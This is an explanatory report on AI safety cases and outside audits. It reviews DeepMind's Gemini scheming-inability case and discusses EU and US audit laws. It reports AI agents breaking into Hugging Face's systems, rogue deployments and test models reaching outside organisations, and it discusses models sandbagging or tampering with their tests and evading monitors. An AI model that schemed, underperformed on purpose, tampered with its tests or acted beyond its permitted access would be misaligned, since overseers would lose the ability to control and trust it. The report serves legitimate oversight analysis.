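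Under this approach, the regulator sets a safety goal, and the company chooses how to meet it and argues that it has done so. The company usually knows its own technology best, and detailed rules tend to lag behind a fast-changing industry. The drawback is that the company writes the argument in its own favour.

### A short case for the obstacle detector

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds people lying on the track". Evidence is a measurement or record, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim.

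A short safety case for the freight train's obstacle detector, with invented details, could make the top claim that on this line, at up to 120 km/h, version 4 of the detector wrongly reports a clear track no more than once in ten million hours. The claim expires when the train, the software or the route next changes. The argument is that six smaller claims together establish the top claim.

| | Claim | Evidence |
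|---|---|---|
| 1 | The specification covers every obstacle and condition the train will meet on this line | Hazard analysis, route survey, reports from track workers |
| 2 | Version 4 meets the specification | Tests of each channel on unseen images, track trials, a test of whether the channels fail together |
| 3 | Everyone who analysed hazards, trained the network or tested it was competent for that task | Observed samples of their work, interview records |
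| 4 | The checkers were independent of the builders, and the developers never saw the test images | Reporting lines, access logs, the assessor's contract |
| 5 | Every train runs the version that passed, with the same cameras and settings | Automatic comparison with the approved copy, inspection records |
| 6 | The operator maintains the conditions that the tests assumed, and stops the trains if it cannot | Records of lens cleaning, weekly checks and past stoppages |

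A safety case made only of test results would contain only claims 1 and 2. Claims 3 and 4 give reasons to believe the evidence for those two claims, and claims 5 and 6 connect the tests to the train running today. Bloomfield and Rushby count configuration control, the subject of claim 5, among the minimum requirements for trusting any system.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

A table like this is easy to write and believe. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the main hazards in assurance as complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. They developed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, that requires people to look for reasons to doubt.

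It starts with the argument, in which each step should normally be deductive, so if the smaller claims are all true, the larger one must be true as well. Writers may use only five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim with another that implies it, splitting a claim into parts, calculating a result, or bringing in evidence. A "side-claim" states what makes the step valid. For the train, the side-claim would be that the six claims cover everything that could make the detector fail in service. The table offers no evidence for that, so a strict reviewer would send it back.

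The next task is to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. "The test images contain no snow" is a defeater for claim 2. The company can refute it by testing in snow, narrow the top claim so that the trains stop when it snows, or accept the doubt as a residual risk if it assesses that risk and finds it small enough. "The designer and the tester used the same AI model" is a defeater for claim 4. A finished case has no open defeaters apart from the accepted risks. Bloomfield and Rushby want "indefeasible confidence", meaning that one cannot conceive of any new information that would change the decision. That is a demanding standard, though what people can conceive of depends on who takes part in the assessment.

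Evidence gets the same sceptical treatment. One measure of how strongly evidence E supports a claim C is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

An assessor can judge the strength of evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a good detector has a 95% chance of passing a summer test, and a poor one that fails in snow has a 50% chance. An assessor who began with even odds should be only about 66% confident that the detector is good after it passes. If the test includes enough winter images to cut the poor detector's chance to 5%, while the good one's stays at 95%, a pass should make her 95% confident. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain.

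### Placing the model in its system

Safety cases for the most capable AI models usually cover what the model can do, not the setting in which it is used. Habli and colleagues at the University of York think this leaves too much out, because harm depends on who uses the model, for what purpose, and with what other equipment. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) has four layered parts.

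The top layer is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system, who bears its risks and whether the trade-offs are justified. The next layer is a safety argument for each system that contains AI, covering its hazards, operating conditions, backups and human oversight. The bottom layer has one kind of argument for AI models trained for a single purpose and another for general-purpose models. A case can link the two arguments if one model builds on the other.

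One of their examples is a satellite with a neural network that detects wildfires and alerts a ground station. The hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. The service must therefore find 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, locate each one to within 200 metres, and inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. Tests on stored images could support the 95% figure but could not show that the service meets the three-hour limit, which also depends on when the satellite passes over and how quickly people on the ground forward the alert.

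Maintenance fits naturally into this structure because the system argument has to hold for the system's whole operational life. But none of the four parts is dedicated to the competence or independence of the people making the case. An author who wanted to include the train's claims 3 and 4 would have to add them to each layer.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF surveillance aircraft Nimrod XV230 took on fuel from a tanker over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor came eleven minutes later. Within another minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. All 14 people on board died.

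BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*) and found that it had missed the key dangers.

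Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints Haddon-Cave's summary. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", but gave its customer a misleading picture when it handed the work over. The ministry's team then rated the relevant fire hazard, H73, as tolerable. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, the same mistake NASA's reviewers had made about the shuttle's O-rings.

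An open hazard is much like an unanswered defeater, so under the rules of Assurance 2.0 the Nimrod case would have been unfinished. This would have helped only if someone had refused to accept the unfinished case, and the ministry was poorly placed to do so. In its chapter on the ministry's organisation, *The Nimrod Review* describes a goal of cutting output costs by 20% in five years, which drew attention away from airworthiness. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had already warned of low staffing and declining experience. Appointing an independent adviser did not make up for these problems.

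BAE Systems replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Enemy forces had made investigators cut short their work at the crash scene, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, although investigators had photographs and had recovered crucial recording equipment. But the safety case had left many hazards unresolved, whatever started the fire. The government's remedies were mainly organisational. They included a new military aviation authority and changes to how the ministry managed airworthiness and dealt with industry, according to *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (UK Parliament, 2009).

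### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. She has objected that they invite confirmation bias, in Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and elsewhere. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may explain away signs that it isn't. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* criticises a related "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it, and gives the Nimrod as an example.

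Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, such as the belief that companies always wait until the end of development to write one. They accept that confirmation bias is a real risk. Assurance 2.0 partly addresses this risk by letting engineers state counterclaims, called defeaters, such as "the system is unsafe", and try to refute them. However, engineers who want their system approved can choose weak defeaters they know how to answer, so someone else should probably look for defeaters too.

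Habli and colleagues at York also defend the safety case as a shared way of thinking about risk. They argue that it becomes a bureaucratic exercise when an organisation adopts the document without the mindset. The Nimrod safety case fits this description well, but the defence is convenient because supporters can blame any failed safety case on the wrong mindset.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". In a review of her paper, also titled *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson calls this a bold statement and notes how much attention it attracted after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Comparing industries cannot show what effect safety cases have, because offshore drilling is dangerous in itself and Britain introduced offshore safety cases in response to a disaster.

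### Six outsiders and one safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an external attempt to find flaws in it. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. The team had expertise in system safety, machine learning, AI evaluation and governance, though some members had never worked on a safety case.

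All six first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, to avoid adopting one another's views. They then divided the work, using Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield had helped develop that method, so the review is not an independent test of it.

DeepMind's argument has a simple form:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, meaning enough understanding of what it is and where it is running to make use of it.
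2. The model lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

The conclusion follows if the first two statements are true. DeepMind based the second on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers praised the case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to release the tests, and said DeepMind was unusually explicit about the case's weak points.

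### Undefined harm and an unspecified system

DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm". DeepMind researchers had written in another paper that society should decide which harms were severe. The reviewers could not assess the claim without a definition, so they chose their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. DeepMind's paper also did not precisely define "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness".

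It was also unclear what the "AI model" included. In use, a language model works with other software that gives it instructions, memory and tools. The reviewers therefore mapped the system themselves and identified eleven components, ranging from the person who sets the task to the access controls, the logs and the incident response procedure. DeepMind's tests examined only one of the eleven, the language model itself.

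The other ten matter because they can supply abilities that the model lacks. Stored notes from earlier sessions can reveal where it is running. Software that carries out long sequences of actions can produce a harmful result from steps that each look safe to a monitor. In the terms of the BIG argument, DeepMind had written the bottom layer without the system argument above it.

DeepMind said that the case covered "internal deployment". The reviewers could not tell whether that meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome.

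The tests were narrower than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were similar checks of whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. The reviewers concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model did badly on these tasks, but weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had acknowledged but not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

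### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and the need for stealth

DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a misaligned model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans. The safety case listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion.

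They cited two failures in response. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and ordinary checks failed, so no stealth was needed.

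Of the two examples, only CrowdStrike clearly meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate sabotage. But checks that let a harmful update through by mistake would probably have let the same update through if someone had written it on purpose. CrowdStrike is therefore a good reason to reject the premise as DeepMind worded it, though it does not show how likely a misaligned model would be to get such access.

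The comparison with employees has other problems, and DeepMind itself had listed several of them. AI models work faster than people and can produce more code than anyone has time to review. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

Some routes to harm do not require a misaligned model. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a researcher tests an AI agent in an environment that is meant to be isolated but has an open internet connection. The reviewers judged this scenario moderately plausible and thought it required neither stealth nor situational awareness. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached outside organisations through this kind of connection, though without harm on the scale the reviewers envisaged.

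### The organisation missing from the case

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. The first attacked the tests and the second the reliance on human oversight. In the third, they argued that tests of a product can never justify deploying a system capable of severe harm unless there is also assurance about the organisation behind it. They described four ways in which a case based on the product alone can fail:

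| Missing assurance | How the case could fail |
|---|---|
| Configuration management | The developer keeps updating the model between major releases, so the results may describe a version that nobody uses any more |
| Integrity of the tests | A model used inside the company could tamper with the software that tests it, or underperform on purpose |
| Safety governance | Commercial pressure weakens oversight, and nobody has a defined power of veto |
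| Culture and competence | Staff do not catch weak methods before the results become safety evidence |

In their view, any one of these is enough to undermine confidence. The four correspond roughly to claims 3 to 6 in the train's safety case. DeepMind had conceded that economic incentives might lead a developer to weaken oversight, but its safety case contained no commitment or governance structure to prevent this.

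The point about competence is the least fair, because DeepMind's researchers had spotted and published the weaknesses the reviewers cite, which is a sign of competence. As examples of weak methods, the reviewers quote DeepMind's remarks that its human comparison scores "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and that its thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary". They would expect a proper competence process to catch such problems before anyone relied on the results.

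The counter-case convincingly describes what the published case lacks, but it does not show that DeepMind has no change control or that nobody there can veto a release. Its general principle comes from established practice in aviation, cars, nuclear power and medical devices. The reviewers cite no data showing that safety cases without organisational claims fail more often. They also left out their detailed diagrams for two of the three counter-cases to save space, so readers cannot check every step.

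### What the reviewers could not see

DeepMind clarified the meaning of its top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents. They had no hazard log, no risk targets and no details of which teams used the model or who supervised it. A reviewer hired by the developer might see more of this but would be somewhat less independent.

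The reviewers could not establish what the safety case was for. DeepMind cites it in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, a public summary of the model, which suggests that it played a part in the release. But DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standard appropriate to a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant the case only as research, many of the gaps are much less serious. The reviewers also accept that such gaps are common across the field. The published review contains no reply from DeepMind, so readers cannot tell which criticisms DeepMind accepts.

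DeepMind had already identified ten of the 20 defeaters in the reviewers' list. On those ten, the review mostly pressed DeepMind to justify its position. DeepMind had expected its case to hold in the near future despite these doubts, but had not estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable. The other ten defeaters were new, and included the narrowness of the tests and the information that a deployment might give the model.

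Time is also limited. DeepMind limited its case to the model and any immediate successors within four months. A review that began on the day of publication and took three months would leave about a month to act on it, and this review covered only one round of criticism. The reviewers say closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information, instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

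### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, write that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence for using them in regulation. In practice, they say, industries adopt safety cases because the approach looks sensible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that most other safety activities also lack robust evidence. That comparison is fair, but it gives no reason to be confident in safety cases.

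The history of adoption makes it hard to tell whether safety cases prevent disasters. If major disasters occur at random, about once every 20 years on average, an industry that introduces safety cases after one has about a 37% chance of having no more for the next 20 years, even if the safety cases make no difference. Industries that have just had a disaster also tend to change their equipment, their managers and their regulator, so an improvement could have several causes. The Nimrod accident is equally weak evidence against safety cases, because it shows that a bad one can miss a fatal hazard, not that the aircraft would have been safer without one.

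The evidence is too weak to say whether safety cases reduce accidents. There is better evidence that outsiders can find faults in a company's argument once it is written down. The reviewers could not have tested DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm if DeepMind had not published it.

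## Outside auditors: what the law requires and who pays

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to rely mostly on what the company chose to publish. A law can give outsiders the right to see more, and can keep a product off the market until they approve it. In most of the schemes below, however, the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

### When a company may assess itself under EU law

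The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that already need outside approval under older laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Before selling the system or putting it into use, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the legal requirements.

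For example, software that watches a road tunnel through cameras and closes a lane when a car breaks down is a safety component in road traffic management. That use is on the list, and the provider alone assesses the software. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that development and later monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No outsider has to approve this first, though national authorities can investigate later.

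Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment, such as a tool that looks for strokes in brain scans, normally needs approval from a notified body. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. The AI Act adds its own requirements to this procedure.

| | Tunnel software | Stroke software |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | On the list of sensitive uses | A product that already needs outside approval |
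| Who assesses it | The provider | A notified body |
| Who can examine the data and model before sale | The provider's own staff | The notified body, which can request the data, run its own tests and, if other methods fail, inspect the trained model |
| When the AI Act's high-risk duties begin | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Of the eight areas on the list, only biometrics can require a notified body, and providers can usually avoid even that by fully applying official European standards. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment at first because existing certifiers have experience mainly with product safety. That is a practical reason, but it means the type of assessment depends more on older product laws than on the possible harm. A system that could miss a breakdown in a tunnel may therefore get less outside checking than one that could misread a scan, even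 though the tunnel failure could kill more people.

Both providers need a written quality management system. The Act lists 13 subjects the system must cover, including testing, data management, change control, incident reporting, resources and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. They cover much of what a railway assessor would examine. But the self-assessment procedure does not require the person checking the tunnel software to be independent of its developers, whereas IEC 61508 calls for an independent person even at SIL 1.

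The duties for listed uses were originally due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates, which became law on 27 July 2026. The medical device rules already apply, so the stroke software needs a notified body in the meantime.

A medical device manufacturer chooses its notified body and pays the fees. The Medical Device Regulation makes it harder to shop around for a lenient body, because a manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications.

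### State audits of frontier developers

Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over the law, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission outside audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

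Two Californian bills focused on auditors. SB 813, as first drafted, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer could use its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would create a public register and require AI auditors to enrol in it.

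Broadband Breakfast's November 2026 account of state laws that could serve as models for Congress mentions neither bill. The only California law it names is SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. California's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, so any bill that had not passed by then lapsed.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would create two kinds of outside check.

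A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to write and publish a safety framework. Each year it would hire a third party to audit whether it had followed the framework, and publish a redacted report. The auditor would need proven competence. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, although the developer could pay for the audit.

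A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were good enough, whereas an annual auditor could pass a company that follows a weak framework. The verifier could see unredacted records "at any time", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

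Under the bill, protection is good enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The freight train's obstacle detector had a numerical limit on dangerous errors, but the verifier would have no such limit to apply and would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass deaths. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and a developer would have reason to prefer the one that gave more weight to benefits.

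If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could restrict or suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full finding. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day per violation.

The rules on licences also give verifiers a reason to warn developers about problems. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might collect fees for years before anything exposed its mistakes.

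A serious weakness that did not yet threaten an imminent catastrophe would be harder to deal with. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the licensed-verifier model, supported the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix such weaknesses earlier. Trahan's proposed revisions of 19 November would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

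Trahan's revisions would also let stricter state laws survive. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill's original text would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits. Trahan's summary lists the Illinois law as a target, so the original bill could have displaced the Illinois audits before they began.

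None of this was law by the start of December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the full House might vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that he had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses meets on 3 January 2027, and the bill will have to start again if it has not passed by then. Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*).

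### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. It describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff correct the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
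4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This structure is sensible in principle, and the board committee lets auditors bypass the managers who want to release a model. However, National Law Review notes that the accord sets no qualifications, independence rules or test methods for the auditors, and does not require anyone to publish their reports. It also does not specify what the committee must do after a serious finding. There is no penalty for ignoring the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

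| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | What the public sees | What a bad finding leads to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A summary | Public disclosure, at least in summary | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | A redacted report | Possible fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from licensed organisations | Decisions on redaction left partly to later rules | Referral to the government if catastrophe is imminent | Bill, under revision |
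| White House accord | The developer | Whatever the company decides to publish | The board committee should see that the company corrects the problem | Voluntary, in effect |

In every row of the table, the developer chooses its own checker. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, is more concerned about what happens after a bad finding. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she argues that outside testers cannot change a company's conduct unless other tools back them up. The accord leaves the response to a bad finding almost entirely to the company.

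### Grading how far to trust an audit

Two auditors can both report that they found no serious problem, even if one spent a week questioning a model through its public interface and the other spent a year inside the company with access to its records. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his co-authors proposed AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. The levels grade how much confidence an audit deserves, unlike safety integrity levels, which apply to the system.

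The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Level 1 of the scale roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, and that Level 4 would be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries that do not trust each other. Levels 2 and 3 give auditors progressively deeper access and better protection against deception. Under the framework, a credible audit needs secure access to information that the company does not publish.

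The levels would be useful in a law like the one in Illinois, because a published summary could state the level and readers would know how much weight to give it. They do not solve the payment problem, because an auditor with complete access can still soften a report to keep a client.

Brundage's new institute, AVERI, has raised money from sources that include employees of AI companies and an AI insurance business, so some of its funders have an interest in how auditing develops. He expects insurers to demand audits before they cover companies that rely heavily on AI. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audit reports, since they pay when something goes wrong. But they lose only what they have insured, which could be a small part of the cost of a catastrophe.

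### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays comes from environmental audits in India. Many factories in the state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited every year, and each one hired its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 factories. About half, selected at random, kept the existing arrangement. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

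- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine dust from chimneys), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. If the 7% really were in breach, 52 of every 93 factories that received a clean report (56%) were also breaking the limit. This is close to the 59% rate for all factories, so a clean report gave a regulator almost no information about whether a factory complied.

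Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

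The trial could not fully separate the effects of the four changes. Removing the factory's power to choose and pay its auditor may have mattered most, but the repeat measurements may have mattered as much. A law that created a central fund but left out the repeat measurements could achieve much less than the trial did.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* says that if an analyst would not give a bundle the top grade, AAA, the bank could take its business to a more obliging agency. The agencies had government recognition, much like the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in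 2006 were later downgraded.

This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, because nobody can rerun 2006 with the agencies paid differently. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, which was partly a shared error that even honest checkers can make. But the case seems closer to frontier AI than factory inspection in Gujarat does, because the market had a few large agencies, wealthy clients and losses that fell mostly on other people.

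Scholl argues that verifiers who compete for AI clients will do the minimum the rules allow, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Assigning verifiers to clients at random would prevent this, but he objects that it would also remove the competition meant to encourage better methods. The example of Gujarat may partly answer his objection, because auditors there could not win clients but could earn more by being accurate. That incentive works only if someone can check whether the audits were accurate.

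### How far Gujarat applies to AI

Changing how auditors are paid will not give them better ways to measure AI risk. A technician can repeat a chimney measurement with a probe and compare the result with a numerical legal limit, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

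Gujarat had enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful, but few organisations have the skills and security to examine a frontier model. If two qualified verifiers served five developers, each would depend heavily on the industry's goodwill even if they were assigned at random. Gujarat's factories also had reason to take an honest report seriously because the regulator could shut them down, whereas a developer that has signed the White House accord faces no comparable threat.

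The Gujarat method would work much better for the parts of an audit that concern records and routines. An inspector can check whether the company tested the version it released, whether supervisors answered staff objections in writing, and whether anyone changed a pass mark after seeing the results. These questions usually have definite answers that a second inspector can verify. If an auditor reports on 100 such items and gets ten wrong, carelessly or on purpose, a second inspector who rechecks 20 at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one of the ten.

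For judgements about the risk itself, the best the law can do for now is probably to protect the auditor from the client. One way would be a central fund paid for by a levy on developers. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) suggests another, in which the company would still provide the money but could not withdraw it, and could remove members of the oversight body only for good cause. Yoshino and Lemos are themselves members of the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta. By the board's own count, Meta has at least partly adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. That count does not show whether the funding arrangement works, and deciding whether a post should stay online is very different from judging a model.

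### The outside reviews of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). This gave them more access than the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had.

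METR published its findings on 26 August and lists them in its *Featured Research*. It says there that it does not accept payment for such work, but that companies including OpenAI have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for use. Refusing fees removes the conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits. But METR needs access to frontier models to study them, and a company can withdraw that access as easily as it can end a contract. METR's independence therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI keeps cooperating when METR criticises it.

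The review had other limits. METR called it a "brief" investigation and concentrated on the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Whether OpenAI's managers had adequate authority to stop unsafe tests is a separate question, closer to those the NTSB asked about Uber. The NTSB has the legal power to demand records, whereas METR and Redwood had to rely on what OpenAI agreed to show them. They also began only after the harm had occurred.

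METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thanked the companies for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier reviews had allowed. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the developer's permission, but could not make them highly robust. It expected this limitation to weaken substantially within months.

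The July incident did not exactly match that scenario, but the report was right to draw attention to agents acting outside their developers' control. The companies were free to decide what to do about the report. This fits Bogen's argument that outside testing needs some enforcement power, though nobody can tell whether a legal duty to respond in May would have prevented the July incident.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

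On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators more access. Within about three weeks the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

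The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the account the researchers posted on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face review. He said the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

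Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang warned that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. All three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR.

OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to placing them inside the company.

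The public statements do not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and the researchers can describe only what the company told them. Employers have a legitimate reason to protect secrets even from a trusted auditor, who may also work with competitors. But if Korbak's account is correct, OpenAI punished him for contact with the reviewers that was part of his job. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may become more cautious about answering auditors' questions, because they cannot see what he did wrong.

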